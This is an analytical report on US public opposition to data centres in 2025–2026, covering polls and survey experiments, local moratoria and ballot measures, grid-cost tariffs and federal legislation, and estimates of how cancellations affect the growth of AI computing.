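Bills could still matter a good deal despite this result. Higher bills, pollution and new jobs are all part of quality of life, so controlling for quality of life hides some of their influence. Suppose a man expects a data centre to raise his bill, and therefore opposes it and says that it would make life in his town worse. The analysis would attribute much of his opposition to quality of life instead of to his bill. Opposition can also affect answers about quality of life, since someone who already dislikes the project will probably say that it would make the town worse.

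The survey is also out of date. In November 2025 it found 40% in support and 32% opposed, but opponents now outnumber supporters. The beliefs that separated the two groups then may not explain why so many people changed their minds in 2026.

### Experiments with figures and messages

Clark and Halsey ran the most direct test of whether footprint figures change people's minds, giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. Everyone in their survey read that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third also read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminium smelter.

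The comparisons made little difference, and more than 60% of every group opposed a local data centre. This is evidence against the idea that people would accept data centres if they saw the numbers in context. But each version mixed a comparison that makes the figure sound large with one that makes it sound ordinary, so their effects may have cancelled out.

The survey also had no comparison group that answered without seeing any figures. YouGov had found only 32% opposed in the Harvard poll a month earlier. Reading two large numbers may therefore have raised opposition considerably, but the samples and questions differed too much to be sure.

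The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports much larger effects. The Rainey Center, a policy group that favours building data centres, told 1,010 registered voters in May that many sites fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years. Afterwards, 37% said they were more supportive and 6% said they were less so, a net gain of 31 points. The group concludes that opposition rests on misinformation, but what it told voters is itself misleading, because closed-loop sites can still have cooling towers that evaporate water.

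The pollsters had no comparison group and asked people whether they had changed their minds instead of measuring it. All eight of the other arguments tested also did well, with net scores from 24 to 37. Lower property taxes scored 36, manual jobs 35 and the race with China 30. When such different arguments do almost equally well, many respondents are probably just agreeing with whatever they have read.

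Fewer people support the argument about China when they have to choose. In the same poll, 48% would put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centres went overseas, while 28% would make it easier to build at home. Power 107's *Data center opposition more important than competition with China* reports a June poll in which 41% of Trump voters and 19% of Harris voters put competition with China first. This 22-point gap is twice the one Pew found on energy costs.

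In POLITICO's January poll, half of respondents and 49% of Harris voters supported a plan to build more data centres in the United States. Harris voters' support fell to 28% when the question described a push by Trump to build data centres to develop AI models. That wording added both Trump and AI, so either could have caused the drop.

A later Public First poll suggests that AI accounts for much of the fall. In August, 41% of people who planned to vote Democratic supported data centres for online banking, streaming and photo storage, but only 29% supported them for training AI, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). That is a 12-point drop without any mention of Trump, compared with 21 points in the January poll. Republican voters' support fell 8 points, from 54% to 46%.

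Stated support for data centres falls when people are asked to consider higher bills. Among people who had backed a local data centre in January, support halved when POLITICO's pollsters added a hypothetical $10 to the monthly electricity bill. At $25, only 39% still supported it. Data centres may already add close to $10 a month to household bills in PJM's region.

The best test of several features at once is *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (Heering and Voeten, 2025), in which people in Germany judged invented data centres whose features varied at random. The operator's nationality had the largest effect. People much preferred German and European companies to American and Chinese ones, and this preference held even against substantial rises in electricity prices. Heering (2025) wrote that local electricity prices and water use also mattered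 a lot. Reminding people about Europe's digital independence raised support only slightly.

None of these experiments gave people a false footprint figure and then corrected it for some of them, or attributed the same claim to a Democrat for half the respondents and to a Republican for the rest. Researchers could test a correction by showing one group the claim that an email uses a bottle of water, a second group the claim and its correction, and a third group neither. If the correction changed what people believed about water but not whether they wanted a data centre, the claim would look more like a justification for their view of the data centre than a cause of it.

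### Causes and justifications

People most often cite water and electricity when they explain their concerns about data centres. In UVA's June survey, opponents in both parties used the words "water" and "power" most. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a March survey of 2,187 people in which 45% chose electricity use as their biggest environmental concern about data centres and 27% chose water use. Jacobs reports in *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* that Andy Masley reviewed polls and concluded that local environmental and economic harms drive the opposition.

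The reasons people give for their opinions are weak evidence of what causes those opinions, because people agree with most concerns a pollster offers them. In a July poll for ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 77% worried about higher bills, 74% about water and 77% about deals made without public input.

UVA's researchers reach a different conclusion from Masley. They randomly assigned people to judge a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. Cole's *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres exceeded even opposition to nuclear plants. She attributes this to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes people as judging the whole AI industry. The experiment is good evidence that people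 treat data centres differently from other large buildings, but weaker evidence that distrust is the reason, because the researchers did not vary trust at random.

Other evidence points to sources of dislike besides the footprint. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters in a June poll would keep out a data centre with no special rules for AI, but only 38% would keep out one with AI safety rules. Such rules don't reduce a data centre's use of water or electricity. The institute campaigns for them, so its exact figures should be treated with caution. In Germany, where concern about electricity is also common, a poll for the industry association eco found over four times as much support for more data centres as opposition (*Majority of the population supports the expansion of data centres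 in Germany*). That poll asked about the country as a whole, and people usually answer such questions more favourably than questions about their own area.

However, general dislike of AI cannot easily explain the rise in opposition. Annenberg found no significant change in Americans' expectations of AI or their demand for regulation while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. Something more specific to data centres must have changed, and higher bills, local disputes and political campaigns are all plausible causes.

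Claims about bills probably cause some of the opposition to data centres, since support falls when poll questions include a price. The evidence that claims about water and national electricity totals cause opposition is weaker. Many people seem to use these figures to explain a distrust they already feel, and the exact number may hardly matter to them. Party affects how strongly people object and how they respond to Trump's name, but it explains little of why his own voters turned against nearby data centres while he was promoting them.

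## Laws, moratoria and ballot measures

City councils, state regulators, local voters and Congress set new terms for data centres in 2025 and 2026. Most measures concern where companies may build and who pays for the grid, and few deal with carbon emissions.

### Refusals, moratoria and taxes

A local government can block a data centre by refusing to rezone its land or to supply it with water. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of a large development called Project Blue, after many residents objected to its water use. The developer later switched to air cooling and pursued the project outside the city limits. The claim about water was a reasonable basis for the vote, because refusing annexation kept the project off the city's water system. However, air cooling can shift some of the water use to power plants elsewhere.

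In April 2026 Maine's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, to last until late 2027 while the state studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. The moratorium's supporters cited the risk to electricity bills and the grid. Maine had hardly any large data centres, so they cannot have caused its past price rises, which had more to do with gas and storms. The argument for studying the effects first was stronger, since a delay is less disruptive before construction starts.

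Most states exempt data centres from sales tax, and some governors who once recruited the industry now want to end the exemption. Levy (2026) reported in *Politicians scramble on data centers after putting their voters on the hook* that Katie Hobbs, Arizona's Democratic governor, called her state's exemption a $38 million "corporate handout". That argument is about public revenue and doesn't depend on any claim about electricity, water or carbon use. Hobbs also proposed charging data centres a penny for each gallon of water they use.

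The fee would raise about $9 million a year in Maricopa County if data centres there use the 900 million gallons that Mahmood expected for 2025. It might not change how they cool their servers. A site with 100 megawatts of computing that evaporates a litre per kilowatt-hour would take in about 300 million gallons a year and pay $3 million. In Han and colleagues' comparison of two Nevada sites, the mainly dry-cooled one used 6 to 10% more electricity for the same computing load. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that increase would cost the Arizona site $4 million to $7 million a year. A company that switched to mainly dry cooling would also save on ordinary water charges, so the fee could make switching worthwhile at some sites, but it is too small to do so without those savings.

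Minnesota's 2025 law requires data centre developers who plan to use a lot of water to consult the state's natural resources agency early. It also ended the tax exemption for data centres' electricity but extended the one for their equipment. The state's House was evenly split between the parties at the time, so the law needed votes from both. An early review fits the evidence on water better than a flat fee, because some utilities can easily supply a volume that others can't manage.

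### How a large-load tariff works

A large-load tariff sets special rates and contract terms for very large customers. According to Levy, states and utilities have required technology companies to sign long contracts, pay for the power plants and lines they need, and make large down payments in case they go bankrupt or use less electricity than planned.

Virginia's utility regulator approved one such tariff, called GS-5, in November 2025. From January 2027, it applies to customers of Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, that need 25 megawatts or more. They sign 14-year contracts and have to pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity (the lines that carry the power) and 60% of their contracted generating capacity, even if they use less. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the tariff as part of a shift towards charging costs to the customers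 who cause them.

Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts but never needs more than 40. Assume lines cost the utility $60,000 a year per megawatt and generating capacity costs $120,000, close to the latest price in PJM's capacity auction.

| Yearly cost | Utility's cost for 100 MW | Customer pays without a minimum | Customer pays under GS-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines | $6.0 million | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
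| Generating capacity | $12.0 million | $4.8 million | $7.2 million |
| **Total** | $18.0 million | $7.2 million | $12.3 million |

Without the minimum, the utility would have to recover $10.8 million from other customers. GS-5 cuts that to $5.7 million. Most of the $5.7 million is for generating capacity, which the utility may be able to use for another customer. A line to an empty building is much harder to reuse, which is a good reason for the higher minimum on lines.

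Backers of these tariffs argue that underused or abandoned data centres leave other people to pay their costs. The evidence supports this, because fixed costs don't disappear when a customer uses less. E3 (2026), a consultancy's analysis of GS-5, concludes that data centres' steady use of the grid can even ease the pressure on rates if the tariff includes suitable protections. But a tariff cannot prevent a shortage of power plants from raising the market price for everyone, and in PJM that price increase has been the largest measured effect of data centres on bills.

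Regulators usually approve tariffs after formal hearings, so there is often no party vote to examine. A law can also leave the hardest decisions to regulators. Oregon passed a law to protect smaller customers from data centres' power costs, and Levy found a consumer group fighting the state's largest utility over how to carry it out.

### Georgia's utility commission

Georgia elects its utility regulators. In November 2025 Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard unseated two Republicans on the commission, which had been entirely Republican, each with more than 60% of the vote. Levy attributes the result to anger over data centres and bills.

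Bills had risen since 2023 as the commission approved a series of increases for Georgia Power, the main utility. Much of the money went on fuel and two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant, which ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. Data centres cannot explain most of those increases, but they were a better reason to worry about future bills, because Georgia Power was asking to add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity, mainly to serve them. The commission approved the request that December, before the new members took office.

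The election is weak evidence about data centres. Voters may have been punishing the commissioners for the reactors, for high electricity bills or for belonging to Trump's party. Atlanta and other Democratic cities were also choosing local officials that day, while many rural voters had little else on the ballot. The size of the victory still gave politicians in both parties a reason to take electricity bills seriously before the 2026 elections.

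### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Supporters of restrictions won all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The table covers the 34 measures that Trapnell assigns to a state.

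| State | Measures | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio | 21 | Restrictions, including outright bans and bans above 25 megawatts |
| Illinois | 7 | Support for a moratorium or restrictions; rejection of advisory questions in favour of data centres |
| California | 1 | Ban |
| Florida | 1 | Ban on new facilities |
| Nevada | 1 | Rejection of a proposal to allow data centres in the Eldorado Valley |
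| New Jersey | 1 | Rejection of an advisory question in favour of data centres |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Voter approval required for developments costing over $450 million |
| North Dakota | 1 | Rejection of extra reviews for industrial developments |

The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where the proposal covered industrial projects in general.

A result of 40 to 1 overstates how united the country is. Measures tend to reach the ballot only where a project has already made people angry enough to organise. Counts also mix binding laws with questions that only ask for residents' opinions. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes bans, zoning referendums, agreements with developers and advisory questions. The results are better evidence that opponents can win a local vote once they get one. Opposition in Ohio also extended well beyond the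 towns that voted. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, writes that voters were concerned about energy bills, land use and the effect on the economy. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution.

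A local ban can protect a town's land and water supply, but it is a poor way to lower the town's electricity bills. Ohio buys power through PJM, so if a developer turned away from the city of Piqua builds elsewhere in the region, Piqua's residents face the same capacity price. Their bills would benefit only if enough towns turned developers away to keep the demand out of PJM altogether.

The 25-megawatt limit in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury makes more sense as a limit on water use. Han and colleagues estimate that a site of that size with evaporative cooling would need about 125,000 to 625,000 gallons on its busiest day, which the average small city's water system could spare. A site four times that size could need far more than such a system has. The towns may not have chosen the limit for that reason, and a dry-cooled site above it might use almost no water.

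### The national moratorium bill

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction of new AI data centres nationally until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Its backers cite electricity bills, water use and emissions, as well as the risks of AI itself. Republicans have controlled both chambers since it was introduced, so it has had little chance of passing in this Congress.

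Developers could not escape a national pause by moving to the next town, as they can with a local ban. A national pause would probably also hold down capacity prices in PJM. *Electricity Affordability in the Age of AI*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, objects that slowing data centres alone would not stop electricity prices from rising. That is correct, because gas, storms and old networks also add to costs, but a pause could still make the rise smaller.

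The water claim provides much weaker support for a nationwide ban. Food & Water Watch's figure of 720 billion gallons is several times too high, and a shortage in one river basin is no reason to stop a dry-cooled site in another.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Several members of Congress proposed narrower bills to protect customers. *Spotlight BYOG* (2026), a March summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists four bills on data centres and electricity costs, three of them sponsored only by Democrats. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the fourth, the GRID Act, on 11 February, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). E&E News' *House panel sets vote on data center, grid bills* describes a later House committee session on the issue as the first time Republican leaders had rallied around concrete proposals.

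The main bill at that session was the Ratepayer Protection Act, by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. It would make each state's regulator consider a federal standard for large customers. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* reports that under this standard, data centres needing 100 megawatts would pay the full cost of any new power plants and lines built for them. Evans said the bill would turn Trump's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law.

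The House passed it 417–3 on 16 September 2026, after a 52–0 committee vote. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) lists the three opponents as Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez.

The bill attracted so much support partly because it required little of state regulators, who could hold a hearing, reject the standard and still comply. The committee had also rewritten the definition of a large customer to target data centres, after which steel makers and other heavy users of electricity dropped their objections. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, told Roll Call that the bill was a useful expression of support for what states were already doing but would change little directly.

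The claim by backers of the House-passed bill that data centres can shift grid costs to households is well supported, but the bill's remedy was too weak. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, blocked the bill in the Senate because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026).

Heinrich already had a stricter proposal, the GRID Savings Act. It would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, to make customers of 150 megawatts or more pay for certain grid upgrades, according to a summary from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. FERC itself had ordered six regional grid operators in June to propose changes for large customers. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*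 that ratepayer advocates in five states complained that the order to PJM did not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network.

In August Heinrich also released a data centre energy plan that he meant to pursue if Democrats retook the Senate (Siegel (2026), in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*). By the end of September he had already agreed a much larger bill with two Republicans and another Democrat.

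### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. President Trump signed it on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

Most of the act concerns permits. It changes how agencies review projects under federal laws on environmental impact, water pollution and endangered species. Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that opponents of a project will have less time to sue on environmental grounds, fewer people will be able to sue, and courts will have less power to stop construction. Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) reports that the act also makes it harder for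 a president to cancel permits. Developers of wind and solar farms wanted that protection after the Trump administration held up their projects.

The American Affordability & Jobs Act, as introduced, would give FERC more authority to approve major interstate power lines and require grid operators to plan lines between regions, according to Heinrich's summary, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources).

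EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) gives the most detail on costs. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines that the act covers must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them. A utility must obtain a financial guarantee or other funding before it builds or upgrades equipment for one of these sites. An operator that ends its contract may still owe its share. These terms resemble GS-5 but apply nationally, whether or not a state's regulator chooses to adopt them.

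It is less clear how firmly the act protects household bills. EconoTimes reports that the act bars utilities from charging other customers any extra retail costs tied to these sites. But the consultancy Grid Strategies, which studied the bill before the Senate vote, described a "Ratepayer Protection Floor" that states could put into effect. If states have a choice, some households will get less protection than others. FERC has 90 days to propose rules on cost sharing, or until about 3 March 2027 if the period runs from the signing.

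Utilities will also have to report their electricity sales to data centres separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). That would improve national estimates but, like the survey planned on Form EIA-872, would not give a town figures for a particular building.

The law's transmission rules don't deal with capacity prices, so they cannot "ensure that new artificial intelligence data centers will not increase electricity bills", which is the purpose the Altoona Mirror gives for the law. Faster permits could ease the shortage by getting power plants built sooner, but they could also bring more data centres. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* that Virginia's Democratic senator Tim Kaine and people in Loudoun County, the centre of the state's data centre industry, worried about growth and utility costs.

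The act's effect on carbon is also uncertain, because it depends on which projects developers build. The act should help companies build the new long-distance power lines that wind and solar farms often need. It also eases approval for gas pipelines, and many technology companies want gas plants for their data centres. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, supported the act, while the Sierra Club said it "furthers the buildout of fossil fuels".

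### The figure of $55 billion

Heinrich's office said that the act could make data centres contribute about $55 billion towards transmission over the next decade. The figure comes from *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a Grid Strategies white paper supported by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Data centres might pay about $20 billion of that under existing policy anyway, so the act itself would add about $35 billion. Quoting $55 billion as its benefit exaggerates the effect by more than half.

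Another estimate suggests that $35 billion, or $3.5 billion a year, is a reasonable figure. Developments Today's *Big new power users are both an opportunity and a pricing problem* cites a calculation by the consultancy Concentric that large customers who did not pay their share could shift $120 billion to $169 billion of transmission costs to others over 30 years, or $4 billion to $5.6 billion a year.

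The saving for a household would be small. Customers other than data centres used roughly 3,900 TWh in 2024, on Berkeley Lab's figures. If utilities passed on all of the $3.5 billion and spread it evenly over that usage, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would save about 90 cents a month. The PJM monitor estimates that data centres add about $11 a month in capacity charges. Savings would be larger in regions with many data centres, but the act deals mainly with the smaller of the two costs.

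The estimate also depends on how many data centres companies build and on rules that FERC has yet to write. Goggin and colleagues published it before either chamber had voted. They said that utilities "could" collect the money, so a supporter who says that data centres *will* pay $55 billion overstates the estimate.

### How far votes followed party

Local measures restricting data centres passed in both Trump-voting and Harris-voting towns, and only three members of the House opposed the Ratepayer Protection Act. Votes on BAAJA followed party lines much more closely. In the Senate, 47 of the 49 Republicans who voted supported it, compared with 15 of 46 Democrats, counting the independents who sit with them. In the House, 46 Democrats supported it, about a fifth of the party's members.

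The Democrats' published objections were mostly to parts of the act other than making data centres pay, so the vote totals are a poor guide to which party supported that aim. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada voted against the act because she thought its changes to historic preservation law threatened the sovereignty of Native American tribes. Environmental groups objected to the limits on lawsuits and to helping fossil fuels while Trump controlled the agencies. Hawley, one of the two Republican senators who voted no, had proposed a bill to protect customers from data centres' costs.

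Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in February that data centres were not raising prices. Ten months later, nearly every Republican senator had voted for a law to stop the centres from passing costs to other customers. This change is easier to explain by public opinion than by party loyalty. In an August poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, cited by Roll Call, 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed an AI data centre in their community. The two lead sponsors of the Ratepayer Protection Act, and many of its 35 Republican co-sponsors, faced competitive elections.

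### Why bills succeeded where carbon did not

Neither federal bill set a limit on data centres' emissions. One explanation is that politicians could agree on a policy when its supporters presented it as a way to lower bills. Pew's January survey gives this some support, since the parties differed less over data centres' effect on energy costs than over their effect on the environment. A Republican can also support lower bills without accepting any climate policy.

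The votes don't show whether this explanation is right, because neither chamber voted on a comparable carbon rule. Republican leaders decided which bills reached the floor and did not want to bring one up. A carbon limit might have failed however it was described, and a Democratic majority might have passed one openly presented as a carbon limit.

The policies also differed in what they demanded of companies. Amazon, Google and their competitors had already promised in the White House pledge to pay for their power and infrastructure, and FERC's chair, Laura Swett, told Congress that she believed data centre operators were willing to cover their costs. A binding rule on transmission added fairly little to what the companies had already promised. A limit on emissions, however, could have stopped projects that rely on gas turbines.

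Regulators have also long divided grid costs among customers, and FERC already has the legal authority to do so. Even a U.S. House bill that mentions data centres' environmental impacts bases FERC's authority on its duties to keep rates reasonable and the grid reliable. By contrast, Congress would have had to create most of the system for a carbon limit from scratch.

BAAJA was also a bargain that covered much more than data centres. Republicans got faster approval for pipelines and fewer lawsuits, and Democrats got power lines and protection for permits that a hostile president might cancel. Both sides had reason to finish before Democrats take over the House in January, because Blum reported that any version was considered less likely to pass after that. The cost rules might not have become law on their own, since the House's much weaker bill had stalled in the Senate two months earlier.

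Framing probably helps explain the 417–3 vote, though that bill required almost nothing. For BAAJA, the bargain and Republican control of the agenda explain more. Its Democratic sponsors had not given up on cutting carbon emissions. In the headline announcing that the Senate had passed the act, Heinrich promised lower electricity bills, accountability for data centres, new jobs and lower carbon emissions, in that order.

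## Effects on the growth of AI computing

Local opposition stopped far more US data centre projects in 2026 than in any earlier year, yet construction spending reached a record. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) reports that October's rate was 94% higher than a year earlier. Downing's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (2026) notes that the Census Bureau's spending figures leave out servers and racks, so the total cost of the building boom is much higher.

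The record doesn't prove that opposition has had no effect. Developers usually won approval at least a year ago for the buildings now going up, and spending also rises when materials and labour cost more. Earlier, in February, *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* (Innis, 2026) reported that project delays had caused the first fall in construction since 2020 in the major North American markets. The report's figure leaves out smaller markets, where developers may have been building more.

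### Counts of cancelled projects

Three organisations publish the main counts. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news site Heatmap, tracks regulatory filings and local news, and surveys public officials. Relae is a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. Data Center Watch is a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Heatmap Pro and Data Center Watch sell detailed data on opposition, so both gain when developers worry about it.

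| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gizmodo, citing Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | Not given |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| TechSpot, citing Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Johnson and McLaren, citing Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
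| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |

The two $130 billion figures measure different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* adds delayed projects to blocked ones, while Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations. A project delayed by six months therefore adds its full value to the Data Center Watch total. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) shows that the Data Center Watch total fell by almost half in the second quarter.

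Relae and Heatmap both counted cancellations in the third quarter, but Heatmap's total for the planned investment in those projects is twice as large. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so the trackers may have found figures for different projects. Heatmap considers its own total an undercount because of the undisclosed amounts.

Of the 16 canceled projects Relae counted, local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, puts the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million. The figure should almost certainly be $271 billion, since the total for the third quarter alone was $64 billion.

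### Why the totals overstate lost computing

A developer can announce a huge campus before it has a tenant, a loan or a grid connection. Knuhtsen, Barkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, describe Data City, a campus announced at 5 gigawatts, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2026. They found no sign of work in satellite images and little on the developer's website except a contact button. If residents had blocked Data City, a tracker could have recorded 5 gigawatts of lost capacity, more than Heatmap Pro's total for 2025.

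Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centres through permits, filings and satellite images. They were answering a widely repeated claim from the research firm Sightline Climate that half of the US capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported Sightline's finding that up to 11 gigawatts due that year showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

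Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of these projects were never going to open in 2026. In six months, their forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year had changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented space by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to investors, so it has a reason to disparage free ones, but its explanation is consistent with the record construction spending.

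Their evidence is much weaker for later years, and it dates from June, before the third-quarter cancellations. They also say a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so a project that a council rejects in 2026 might otherwise have opened in 2029 or 2030. Most early-stage projects fail anyway, but the next decade's computing will come from the ones that succeed.

They also play down moratoria, arguing that these mostly cover places with little construction. They point out that four Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centres, and they put Maine's planned capacity at under 5 megawatts. The Maine figure is hard to reconcile with the project in Jay that the governor's veto protected, since the vetoed moratorium would have covered only data centres of 20 megawatts or more.

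Some cancelled projects reappear elsewhere. Developers increasingly withdraw before a vote, so that opponents in other counties cannot cite a public rejection, and then apply where local support is stronger. Counts of cancellations include the withdrawal as a loss even if the company builds the same computing capacity in the next county.

Counts of cancellations can also leave out large effects. Oracle plans to use a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and told investors in June that it would be ready in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to have no power until 2029. The state received about 7,155 public comments on the gas plants planned for the site and postponed its decision, and the state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. Opposition slowed each step, but the developers had also chosen a site that needed a new pipeline. A delay of around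 two years at a campus this large could reduce computing growth more than several cancellations, but the Heatmap and Relae totals don't include it.

### Cancelled gigawatts and new grid connections

Gigawatts are a better measure of lost computing than dollars, because a project's announced value may or may not include the chips. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the projects cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts. The article compares this with a forecast that US data centres will need 106 gigawatts in 2035. That makes the cancellations look too small, because it measures one year's cancellations against total demand.

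It is fairer to compare the 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 with one year's growth. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab calculate that their main forecast requires an average of 17.4 gigawatts of new grid connections a year from 2024 to 2030. The cancelled capacity would be 27% of that.

Cancellations in the first nine months of 2026 came to at least 9.4 gigawatts, by a rough estimate from the dollar values in Heatmap's article, which gives no gigawatt figure for that year. Cancellations in the third quarter alone exceeded the 2025 total in dollar value, and the total for the first nine months was twice the third quarter's, so it was more than double that of 2025. The estimate assumes the same dollar value per gigawatt in both years.

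The next step is to allow for projects that would have failed anyway or that moved. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts more than 200 gigawatts of announced capacity worldwide but forecasts that the industry will add only a little over 100 in five years, so a reasonable guess is that developers would have built half of the capacity. There is no good data on how much of that half they rebuild elsewhere, and the table's figure of 50 percent is an assumption.

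| | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled capacity | 4.7 GW | 9.4 GW |
| Share of 17.4 GW | 27% | 54% |
| Share if developers would have built half | 14% | 27% |
| Share if they also rebuild half of that elsewhere | 7% | 14% |

Single projects are small compared with a year's new connections. In June, Fortune (2026) described a withdrawn 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, that would have been 1.4% of the annual total. Developers also have many other proposals. Knuhtsen and colleagues put US requests for large grid connections at over 1,000 gigawatts, so the capacity cancelled in 2026 is less than 1% of the queue.

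State governments can stop far more data centre development than towns can. On 3 August, Texas officials were ordered to audit large projects and temporarily halt new data centre connections (Gaus, 2026, *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas*). Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reports that Governor Greg Abbott's pause covers nearly 50 gigawatts of requests, almost three years of the national growth that Berkeley Lab forecasts.

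Much of that 50 gigawatts is probably for projects that will never be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged 311 of the 410 gigawatts of large requests in Texas to be such phantom demand. If the same share of the paused requests is phantom, about 12 gigawatts are real. That is still more than the estimate for all local cancellations combined in the first nine months of the year, although if the pause ends soon, it will only delay those projects.

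### Other limits on building

Opposition to data centres slows the growth of AI computing only if it removes something that companies are short of. Suppose chip makers can supply enough chips for 15 gigawatts of data centres a year, and developers have approved sites with power for 18. If towns block 2 gigawatts of sites, companies can still install every chip. But if developers had only 14 gigawatts of sites, the same refusals would reduce new computing by 2 gigawatts.

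In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the credit rating agency Moody's considered chip shortages a more pressing limit than local opposition. Data centres were about to take nearly half of the world's supply of memory chips. The article put blocked projects at 8 to 20% of one year's capital spending, an amount the largest companies could absorb. In December, by contrast, Blum called power the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

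The IEA's annual outlook in November 2026 listed delayed grid connections and shortages of power equipment as limits on growth, alongside shortages of memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. The agency also found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas and 3 to 5 years for one transformer part. They also report that several large equipment makers are sold out of their main products for the next 3 to 4 years. Gas turbines take years to arrive too, so a company that generates its own power to avoid the grid also has to wait.

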